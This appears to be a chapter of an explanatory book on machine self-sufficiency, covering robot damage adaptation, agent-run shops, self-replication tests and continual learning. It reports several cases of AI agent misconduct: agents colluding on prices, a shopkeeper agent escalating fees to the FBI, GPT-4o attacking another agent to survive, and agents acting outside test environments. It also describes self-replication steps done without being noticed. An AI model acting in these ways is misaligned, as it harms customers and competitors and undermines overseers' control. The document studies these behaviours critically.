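Damage is harder to plan for than a flat battery because a robot can break in so many ways. Robots that handled damage at all usually tried to diagnose the fault and then followed a plan engineers had written for it. This failed if the diagnosis was wrong or no plan fitted. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) modelled their approach on injured animals, which try different ways of limping until one works.

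One experiment used a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Before the robot walked, a computer simulated millions of gaits for its undamaged body. In each gait, 36 numbers set how the joints moved. The program sorted the gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest it found of each type. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

When the robot senses a drop in performance, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed with a camera. It then revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones, so one failed test can rule out many gaits that rely on a broken leg. The search stops when the measured speed of a tested gait exceeds 90% of the highest speed the robot still predicts for any gait.

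The team ran 240 experiments on the physical robot. They compared the gaits it found with a standard hand-designed gait:

| Condition | Standard gait (metres per second) | Median after adaptation (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
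| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With a damaged leg, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials to find a new gait. If the robot in the charger example walked at these speeds and always drew 20 W, then after losing a leg it would need 90 minutes and 30 Wh to make its 15-minute trip home with the standard gait. With the new gait, it would need about 17 minutes and less than 6 Wh. Changing its gait could save this robot even though the leg stayed broken.

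The method also worked on a robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage. This is a small but real case of adaptation, because the robots had no plan for any particular injury. But people supplied the simulator, chose the features for sorting the gaits and set speed as the goal. The six-legged robot also regained its ability to walk but not its missing leg, so each further injury would leave it with fewer gaits to choose from.

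Later work added obstacles. In *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (2019), a damaged six-legged robot got past a wooden box and reached its goal in all eight runs. Measured by completion time, it recovered up to 88% of the undamaged robot's ability. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025).

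### Robots that absorb parts

A robot needs a body that can be taken apart if it is to replace a broken part. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, built robots from identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. It has a battery, motors and a magnetic connector at each end. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards, but several can join into a robot that can steer or climb over things.

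The team set two conditions for calling a process robot metabolism. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with no active physical help except from robots made of the same components. It may take only energy and material from outside, and the material must be robots or robot parts.

In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape. The shape crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66% faster down a ten-degree slope.

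Another experiment tested repair. Each bar is programmed to contract and detach from neighbouring bars when its battery runs low. The tetrahedron latched on to a fresh bar, dropped the dead one and toppled over twice to get into position. It picked up the replacement a little over three minutes into the recording and later walked away with it. This goes further than Cully's robot, because the damaged body replaced its missing part.

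But in every physical experiment, a person controlled the bars from a keyboard, sending commands or starting pre-written movements. Even with a person in control, folding into a tetrahedron was hard. In their 2024 preprint, Wyder and colleagues report that they adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and the operator first succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. They also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random commands. The flat shape appeared in 44.3% of the runs and the tetrahedron in none. They still argue that the bars could "grow" on their own even moving at random, because the physical experiment showed that a tetrahedron was possible. That may be true given unlimited time, but the batteries would run out long before it happened.

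The experiments therefore show that a body can exchange its parts, but not that a machine can decide when and how to do so. The comparison with metabolism also makes the robots seem more capable than they are. An animal breaks its food down into small molecules and builds its own tissue from them, while these robots take in finished modules, each containing more than $200 of materials. Wyder and colleagues want to build much smaller modules, so that one robot could consist of millions of them.

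### What people still supply

In Columbia Engineering's announcement of the work, Wyder says that truly autonomous robots must "physically sustain themselves" as well as think for themselves. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that this would take, including self-diagnosis, spare parts, protection from the weather and the upkeep of semiconductor factories. Much of what the list covers still comes from people:

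- People supply the energy. Elsie's hutch drew its power from the mains, and the Truss Links ran on batteries with no charging circuit of their own.
- People carry out or direct the repairs. Cully's robot worked around its injuries but could not mend them, and the Truss Links needed an operator to swap a bar.
- People provide the parts. The fresh bar was already lying on the course when the tetrahedron needed it.
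- People manufacture everything. None of these robots could make a magnet or a motor, let alone a chip.

Manufacturing is probably the hardest to replace because it depends on many other industries. A robot that could fit its own gears would still need somebody to make the gears, the steel and the machine tools. Household robots depend on the same industries, however well they handle dishes or laundry.

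Yamakawa concludes that AI systems might need more than a century to become fully self-sustaining at current levels of technology, though human help could shorten this a lot. His forecast is weak evidence about timing because he got the difficulty ratings by asking language models. The list is more useful, though ChatGPT helped draw it up.

### Which kinds of dependence count against a machine

Even the most capable living things depend on others, so a robot should not be disqualified merely for needing a charger. Frank explains that the philosopher Hans Jonas considered need part of being alive. Jonas used the phrase "needful freedom" for the condition of an organism, which is separate from its surroundings but must keep taking in material from them.

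A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has already digested. It dies without a host, but inside one it runs its own chemistry, repairs its own tissue and produces eggs. It maintains itself well, but only in a very narrow range of environments. Similarly, a robot that could look after itself only in one warehouse would be less general, but it would still be self-maintaining.

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* defines a self-sustaining system by what it can do rather than what it is currently doing, so an animal that is asleep or tied up still qualifies. A pet dog relies on its owner for food, but it digests that food and heals its own cuts, and many dogs manage to live as strays. The owner is partly doing things that the dog could do for itself. Similarly, a robot that a technician always plugs in might be able to find the charger itself,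 and the technician would have to stop helping to find out.

Astronauts need other people to send up air, water and food and to maintain a habitable place for them. Their bodies still turn those supplies into working tissue, and the crew can repair some of the equipment. A robot in a heated building with a steady power supply depends on people in much the same way. If it also needs a technician to find and fix its faults, it depends on people more than the astronauts do.

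Most modern city dwellers could not grow enough food, clean their own water or set their own broken leg. If a person who relies on a surgeon still counts as a survivor, it seems arbitrary to exclude a robot that relies on a technician. Wyder's conditions for robot metabolism allow help only from machines made of the same components, which rules out a human technician. The same rule applied to people would allow the surgeon, who is also human.

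A patient who needs a surgeon differs from a robot that needs a human to repair it, and the better reason is that the patient and the surgeon belong to a population that keeps itself going. Humans train their own surgeons and grow their own food, and they did so long before there were robots. No population of robots mines, manufactures and repairs for itself, so if the people left, the robots would eventually stop. What the helper is made of seems a poor reason for the difference. A dog saved by a vet is helped by another species, and a person with a pacemaker relies on a machine for a steady heartbeat, yet both keep the capacity to survive.

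Almost any machine can look self-sufficient if the system is defined broadly enough. A data centre can be said to maintain itself for years if its electricians, suppliers and power company count as part of it. But that system is an organisation of people that uses machines, and the machines themselves may contribute little to its survival.

A machine is less self-maintaining if it relies on others to notice faults, decide what to do about them, or make or fit parts. Needing energy, materials or a suitable temperature does not count against it in the same way. These needs limit where a system can last, but every organism has such limits. The line between supplies and maintenance is not sharp. People have already done much of the manufacturing for a finished module with its own motor and battery, so a robot that needs such modules depends on people more than one that could make its parts from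 sheet metal.

The pacemaker example also suggests that a single yes-or-no verdict is less informative than asking who keeps each essential variable within its limits and how long the system would last if that help stopped. A robot that docks by itself keeps itself charged while the charger works, but it depends on people for its gearbox. It might run for months after they left, until something broke. To test for general-purpose survival, people would also have to leave without warning and let conditions change in unrehearsed ways, because a robot that gets through a technician's planned week off may still fail when someone moves its charger.

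## Software agents left to run on their own

A running software agent has essential variables that someone must keep within limits. It needs access to a computer, money to pay for it, at least one working copy of its files, and a way to recover from its own errors. According to Yamakawa, an AI system can easily copy and store its own software and depends little on any particular hardware, though it still needs some hardware to run on. Losing every copy of its weights ends the agent permanently, whereas running out of money only stops it until someone pays to restart it, because its files survive.

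### A budget for an agent

Suppose an agent has $500, spends $40 a day on computing and other costs, and earns $25 a day. It can pay all its bills at first, but it loses $15 a day. Unless its income or costs change, it will have $5 left after 33 days, which is too little to cover the next day's loss.

| Change | Daily gain or loss | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$15 | 33 days |
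| Start with $1,000 | −$15 | 66 days |
| Cut spending to $30 | −$5 | 100 days |
| Raise earnings to $35 | −$5 | 100 days |
| Cut spending to $30 and raise earnings to $30 | $0 | Until something changes |
| Raise earnings to $45 | +$5 | The balance grows |

If an agent spends more than it earns, starting with more money only delays the day it runs out. To support itself, it has to earn at least as much as it spends and keep a reserve for bad weeks. For example, if an agent earns $45 a day, spends $40 and then loses its only customer, a $500 reserve covers 12 days of costs. If it finds a similar customer on the last of those days, it will have $20 left and need another 96 days to rebuild the reserve.

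Switching to a cheaper model can help, but not if the cheaper model is much worse at the job. If the switch cuts daily spending to $20 and daily earnings to $15, the agent still loses $5 a day.

An agent that earned enough money to cover its own costs would still rely on people to build and repair the computers it runs on. It would have some real independence, like a city dweller who buys food instead of growing it, but less than if it could maintain itself.

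### Simulated shops

Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a similar problem in *Vending-Bench*. Each agent ran one simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers, order by email, wait for deliveries, stock the machine and set prices. A second agent did the tasks that would be physical in real life. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, each scored by the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

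Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while one person, working for five hours without preparation, made $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model failed in some runs. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models finished with more than $500 in cash. In its most profitable run, Sonnet kept ordering goods when it already had plenty in storage, although it could pay the daily fee only in cash.

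The collapses usually began with a small mistake about deliveries. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, but the goods arrived later that day. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then treated the daily fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. An agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions in words instead of issuing the commands. Some runs recovered, including one in which a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent started selling again after it reread an old email and took account of the date.

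Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their memory had filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, 51 days after its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

They also varied GPT-4o mini's budget. With a fee of $5 a day, no run reached day 100, when the fee alone would have used up $500. A starting balance of $2,500 raised sales only slightly. Removing the fee did not raise sales, because the agent tended to let days pass without doing any business. The budget had more effect on how long an agent could keep operating despite its mistakes than on whether it made them.

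*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on a harder problem. One agent managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan to start. Orders took three days to arrive, stock could expire, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The team based the pattern of demand on a real company's sales records but assumed how customers would react to prices and weather.

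All 15 runs, three for each model, ended with more money than they started with. But four of the five models did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for stock and prices. The program finished with about 211,000 yuan, and those four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000. Like the koala, the rule-based program needed very little generality to support itself in a stable niche.

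The language models did not clearly get better at the job with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although Shi and colleagues caution that conditions had also changed. One agent tried four stock transfers that the warehouse could not fill, corrected the mistake, and tried the same four transfers again five days later. Another ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and had not sold any for weeks.

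AutoVend did not charge the agents for their own computing, but the team estimated the cost separately. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 1,117 yuan for each dollar spent on computing, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 31,010. DeepSeek's agent made about a third as much profit, but its computing bill was about 80 times smaller. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, either agent could easily have paid for its own computing, at least in the simulation.

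Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the original test that adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The test lasts a simulated year, and the score is the cash the agent has left at the end. Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In a competitive version, three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because rivals take some of each other's sales. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the competitors agree on a minimum price and soon undercut it.

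### Real shops

Real customers cause problems that a simulation's designers may not anticipate. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking customers and stock. They also added vending machines in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

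One of the most effective changes was a procedure, written by people, that required the shopkeeper agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. A second agent, added as chief executive, helped less. It was supposed to stop the shopkeeper from being too generous, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

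The shop also depended on people to get it out of trouble. An employee proposed that it fix January's onion price in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone else pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also announced that a member of staff had become chief executive after a dubious vote, and the organisers had to reverse the appointment. People approved every purchase, delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Even when the shop was making money, people noticed many of its faults and decided what to do about them.

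Andon Labs then gave agents whole businesses to run. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in 2026 with an agent called Luna in charge. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

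According to Andon Labs figures published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, the shop's balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612 between 4 March and 22 June. The shop took in $17,194 from 512 sales, while the language model's computing cost $15,744. That would leave $1,450 for stock, wages and rent. The balance fell by about $300 a day, and at that rate the remaining money would last about seven more months. This estimate is rough because rent comes out in large payments and a new shop has start-up costs. But unlike AutoVend's agents, this one was far from paying for itself.

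The shop also had protection that an ordinary business lacks. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover rent and operations for three years so the AI could learn without pressure to make a profit. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employed the workers and guaranteed their pay. These arrangements are sensible for the workers, but they mean that even if the shop stays open for years, that won't be evidence that Luna can support it.

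Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff objected, the agent suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. According to figures published by AI Engineer, the café lost about $6,000, before fixed costs, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was in charge. Results improved modestly after GPT-5.5 took over, but other conditions also changed, so the new model may not be the reason.

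### Copying itself to other computers

An agent that depends on a single computer stops if that computer fails or its owner switches it off. A copy on another computer would protect against this, but it would also cost money to run, and a loss-making agent that copies itself goes broke sooner. If the agent in the budget example made a copy that earned and spent the same amounts, the two would together lose $30 a day and use up their shared $500 in 16 days.

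The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the skills an AI system would need to replicate itself. The tasks included buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

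The institute still judged that models were unlikely to manage this in real-world conditions. The tasks were simplified, and models did best at early steps such as getting money and computing power. They struggled with the later steps of copying themselves to a new computer and keeping access to it. A real attempt would also require completing several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four independent steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Retries would raise its chances, but each failed attempt might attract attention.

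The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures probably understate what 2026 models can do on the same tasks. It found no evidence at that time of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves.

### Why long tasks do not measure self-support

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours. The model may finish much faster, so the horizon does not show how long it can run.

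Time horizons have grown quickly. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. METR put an early version of the later Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 12-hour figure is more usable.

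A long horizon would help an agent earn a living, because people pay more for a day's skilled work than for a minute's. But in these tests, someone else chooses the task, pays for the computer and decides what counts as success. An agent on its own would have to keep finding work and getting paid for it.

A 50% success rate is also risky for an agent with no reserve. If it had to finish five jobs in a row to pay its bills, all at the limit of its horizon, where it succeeds half the time, it would manage this about 3% of the time. It might do better with shorter jobs, if they paid enough. AutoVend's rule-based program ran its vending machines profitably for 180 simulated days, although it could not do an expert's work of any length outside them.

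### Acting to continue and being able to

An agent may also act to keep itself going without being able to sustain itself. Yamakawa writes that an AI system could come to do this because its designers built self-preservation in, or because it has the kind of instrumental reasons that Dennett described. Training data may be a third cause, since people write a great deal about trying to stay alive.

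Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for survival behaviour in language-model agents. They placed the agents on a 30-by-30 grid in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of simple agents competing for food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 from a food source. The researchers did not tell the agents to survive, but did tell them that an agent whose energy fell below zero would "die" and leave the world. When food was available, the agents gathered it. GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps.

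In a harsher experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83%. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence.

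Masumori and Ikegami call these results evidence of "genuine survival instincts", which they trace to human writing in the training data. That explanation is plausible, but the results are weak evidence for an instinct. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only about six trials for each condition. The behavior also mostly disappears when someone mentions a game, which makes it look more like a response to the wording. GPT-4o may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about starvation.

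In another experiment, researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed a poison zone and the agent was warned that stepping on it would soon kill it, GPT-4o complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. GPT-4o's refusals don't necessarily mean that it valued its survival over the task, because an agent that dies on the way cannot bring back the treasure.

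We can learn even less from these experiments about the ability to survive. The grid had no food, so an attacker could at best take the other agent's 20 units and stand still for about 20 more steps. Neither agent could have survived for long, whatever it did. The Sonnet agent that closed its vending business had enough money left to operate for months but made no further attempt to use it. Vending-Bench also sent agents an automatic reminder to continue whenever they stopped using their tools, so part of the persistence in those runs was due to the test's design.

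In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their test environments. This matters for safety whatever the cause, but it does not show that an agent could pay for its own computing or keep running if people stopped providing it.

Masumori and Ikegami used only GPT-4o mini when they let agents reproduce freely, because the population grew so fast that running it would have become too expensive. The agents had plenty of energy on the simulated grid, but they could run only as long as the researchers paid for the model.

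## Learning that continues throughout life

If conditions change permanently, a system has to keep what it learns about them without losing the older skills it still needs, which researchers call continual learning. A crow that fails to open a new kind of bin stores the experience in its brain. The AutoVend agent that repeated a mistake it had already corrected used the same language model both times, so anything it had learned from the first failure could only have been in its notes or its context window.

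### Four kinds of adaptation

Suppose a language model answers a shop's customers, and the manager tells it that refunds above $200 now need approval. It can follow the rule for the rest of that conversation because the rule is in its context window. If it also writes the rule in a file, it can look the rule up in later conversations. If someone trains the model on the rule, its weights change and it can apply the rule without looking anything up. A system capable of open-ended adaptation would also devise ways of handling refunds that nobody had asked for, and then build on them.

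| Kind of adaptation | What changes | How long it lasts | Do current models do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting within a conversation | The text in the context window | Until the window clears | Yes |
| Keeping notes | Files or a database outside the model | Until something deletes them | Yes, if developers provide the memory |
| Changing the weights during use | The network itself | Until later training overwrites it | Rarely, and developers run the process |
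| Generating new skills with no fixed target | Any of these, and the tasks too | Indefinitely | Only partly, in research systems |

A model with a rule in its notes can give the same answer as a model trained on that rule, so it is easy to mistake one kind of learning for another. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) separates them by training 20 facts into a model one at a time, then asking questions that don't contain the facts. A right answer that depends on one of those facts must come from the weights.

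Animals learn on many time scales. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) write that animals get used to a sensation in seconds, adjust a movement over hours and keep learning over years. They write that language models have only two time scales, slow training and fast use. Notes fill some of the gap between the two.

### How a network forgets

Developers could simply keep training a model while people use it, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills to new ones. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it is no less of a problem in large language models, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. It happens like this:

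1. Training on task A adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on A. What it has learned is spread over many weights, and most of them help with many different examples.
2. Training then switches to task B. For each example, the algorithm works out which way to move every weight to reduce the error on B.
3. None of the examples come from A, so the algorithm gets no signal when a change ruins the network's answers on A.
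4. The weights settle at values that suit B, and the network fails at A.

A hypothetical network with only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, shows how learning a new task can damage performance on an old one. Its error on task A is 5(θ₁ − 2)² + 0.05(θ₂ − 1)², so the best weights for A are 2 and 1, and the first matters a hundred times more than the second. Its error on task B is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 5)², so any two weights that add up to 5 solve B. Starting from the best weights for A, training on B raises both equally, to 3 and 2. The error on B falls to zero, but the error on A rises from zero to 5.05. Weights of 2 and 3 would also have solved B, with an error of only 0.2 on A, but ordinary training on B doesn't take the error on A into account.

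James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind gave it a reason in 2017 with elastic weight consolidation, a well-known early remedy. It is a version of the weight-locking that Shevlin and colleagues had hopes for. While the network trains on B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

The terms have these meanings:

- L_B(θ) is the error on task B. Ordinary training minimises this term alone.
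- θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is the value it had when training on A ended.
- (θ_i − θ*_A,i)² is the square of the distance the weight has moved since then, so one large move costs more than several small ones.
- F_i is the weight's importance to task A. It comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions on A respond to a small change in that weight.
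- λ sets how much preserving A matters compared with learning B.
- Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. In the example, F is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. With λ set to 1, nearly all the movement shifts to the second weight, which matters much less for A.

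| Stage | θ₁ | θ₂ | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| After ordinary training on B | 3 | 2 | 5.05 | 0 |
| After training on B with the penalty | 2.02 | 2.89 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

This works well because task B can use a weight that matters little to task A. If B required the first weight to be 5, no setting would suit both tasks, and the penalty could only produce a compromise. Each new task also adds penalties, leaving fewer weights free to change. In a real network, F is only an estimate that holds near the old solution.

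Another remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones so that errors on the old task again affect training. This requires storing the old examples. Brains have a comparable arrangement. Transformer describes how the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes gradually. Fellous and colleagues add that sleep consolidates memories daily with minimal interference to older ones.

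### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, which means that it becomes worse at learning new tasks after long training, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They gave a network thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The pairs changed but did not become harder on average, so a network that could still learn normally should have done about as well on late tasks as on early ones. In a 2023 preprint of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model.

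The team found the same problem in a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction kept changing. With a standard learning method, the robot learned to walk, but its performance later collapsed. An animal with this problem would adapt to its first few winters and then fail to adapt to a later one that was no harsher.

Part of the cause is that some units in a network stop responding to anything, so training no longer changes them. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a very small share of the least useful units to new random values. This preserved the network's ability to learn through thousands of tasks. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now says that catastrophic forgetting is also "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The photograph experiment tested how well the network learned each new pair, not whether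 it remembered earlier ones, so it did not establish that. Sutton and Javed have also founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in whether he is right.

Remedies for one of these problems can worsen the other. Holding weights near their old values protects what a network knows but makes it harder for the network to change. Resetting units makes new learning easier but risks erasing some of what the network has already learned.

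### Keeping notes outside the model

Most deployed agents avoid both problems by leaving their weights unchanged and storing what they learn as text. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn this way on a benchmark of 97 banking tasks. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, searches about 700 policy documents and updates a database. A program then checks whether the database is in the right state.

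The agent attempted every task four times. After each attempt it wrote a rule to its memory in the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition it learned only whether it had succeeded. In another it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The baseline was an agent that could search all the documents but had no memory of past attempts.

Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as its baseline when it was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, and 2.6 times as often when it was given corrections. Corrections also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from about 25% to 40%. Each model did better than its own baseline when it read the other's notes, whereas changing one model's weights could not have directly improved the other.

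However, the agent met the same 97 tasks each time, so the test is close to letting a student retake an exam after seeing the answers. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved only 22 at least once with corrections. The study shows that notes help with problems that recur, but it gives much less evidence about unfamiliar ones. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

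Notes need maintenance as they accumulate. Tablan and colleagues' software merges duplicates, removes stale rules and tries to reconcile conflicting ones. Other systems arrange memory in layers. MemGPT, for example, moves material between the context window and a larger store outside it, somewhat as a computer moves data in and out of its fast working memory. Summarising old material saves space but can destroy information. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which summarising lost 60% of the facts and dropped some of the constraints on the agent's behaviour without warning.

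A system can also learn what to keep in its notes by trying changes and retaining those that improve its results. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested two such methods. ACE adds, keeps or drops entries in a playbook, while GEPA repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. GEPA learned financial questions quickly, raising the score by almost 40%, but after it moved on to biology, the financial score fell almost all the way back. The model's weights had not changed, so a system can also forget catastrophically by overwriting its notes.

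### Changing the weights

The same study compared these methods with several that change the weights. The team used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model with eight billion weights, and gave every method the same sequences of training data:

- The model learned three unrelated skills in turn, using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions.
- It learned facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, while the team checked whether it still knew facts that had not changed.
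- It read companies' annual filings from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days.

The Wikipedia scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model's answer matches the right one.

| Method | Unrelated skills | Changed facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the instructions (GEPA) | Quick gains, mostly lost at the next task | Best on new facts, at up to 0.24, but unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Became worse at predicting later years |
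| Fine-tuning anchored to the model's previous version (SDFT) | All three skills ended at or above their starting level | Unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Rose to about 62% on later years |
| Reinforcement learning from right and wrong answers (GRPO) | At least one skill ended below its starting level | 1.6 points above the untrained model on average, without a trade-off against unchanged facts | Accuracy fell |
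| Compressing material into a small add-on (Cartridges) | Little lasting improvement | Little change | Steady at about 55–58% |

No method did well at everything. Anchoring a model to its previous version helped it accumulate skills but hindered it when old beliefs had become wrong. The team calls a failure to revise outdated knowledge "catastrophic memorizing". A foraging animal would fail similarly if it kept visiting a park after the people had gone. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts better but did badly on share prices, where a right answer is often luck.

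The results are also modest in absolute terms. The best score on new facts was only 0.24, and the 62% result for predicting share prices needs confirmation elsewhere because that task is so noisy. The team used one small model with its extended reasoning switched off, and acknowledges that the methods might rank differently with larger models.

In a further test, an agent worked in an email application where each step depended on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-weight model failed every job longer than one step until the team trained it on successful examples from a stronger model. It then completed 40% of three-step jobs but only 6.7% of ten-step jobs. Training can therefore add skills that a small model lacks, but here it relied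 on a stronger model, which a machine on its own may not have.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came closer to learning from experience alone. It stores an agent's attempts and trains on them repeatedly in the background while the agent continues to work. On an adversarial task, updating the weights from this experience prepared the agent better for later situations and caused less forgetting than keeping the experience in the context window. Replaying stored attempts was critical for learning from only a few of them. That matters outside a simulation, where an agent usually cannot return to the same situation and try something else.

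Continual learning already has practical value for narrow systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, applied it to five years of Bosch data to help decide when machines need maintenance. Bosch introduced new product configurations over time, 25 in all, and kept making older ones, so the model had to learn each new configuration without forgetting the earlier ones. Storing all the sensor data and retraining from scratch was often infeasible. Continual-learning methods did more than 40% better than the alternatives on cost-related measures. The task stayed the same throughout, so this problem is much easier than learning whatever new tasks arise in a changing environment.

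### Whether deployed models learn from their users

At least one widely used model, Cursor's Composer, changes its weights in response to use. Composer is the language model in Cursor's programming tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions and turns people's responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

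In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, and the company itself reported them. Whether Composer is a frontier model is debatable. The later Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, but stronger models have since appeared.

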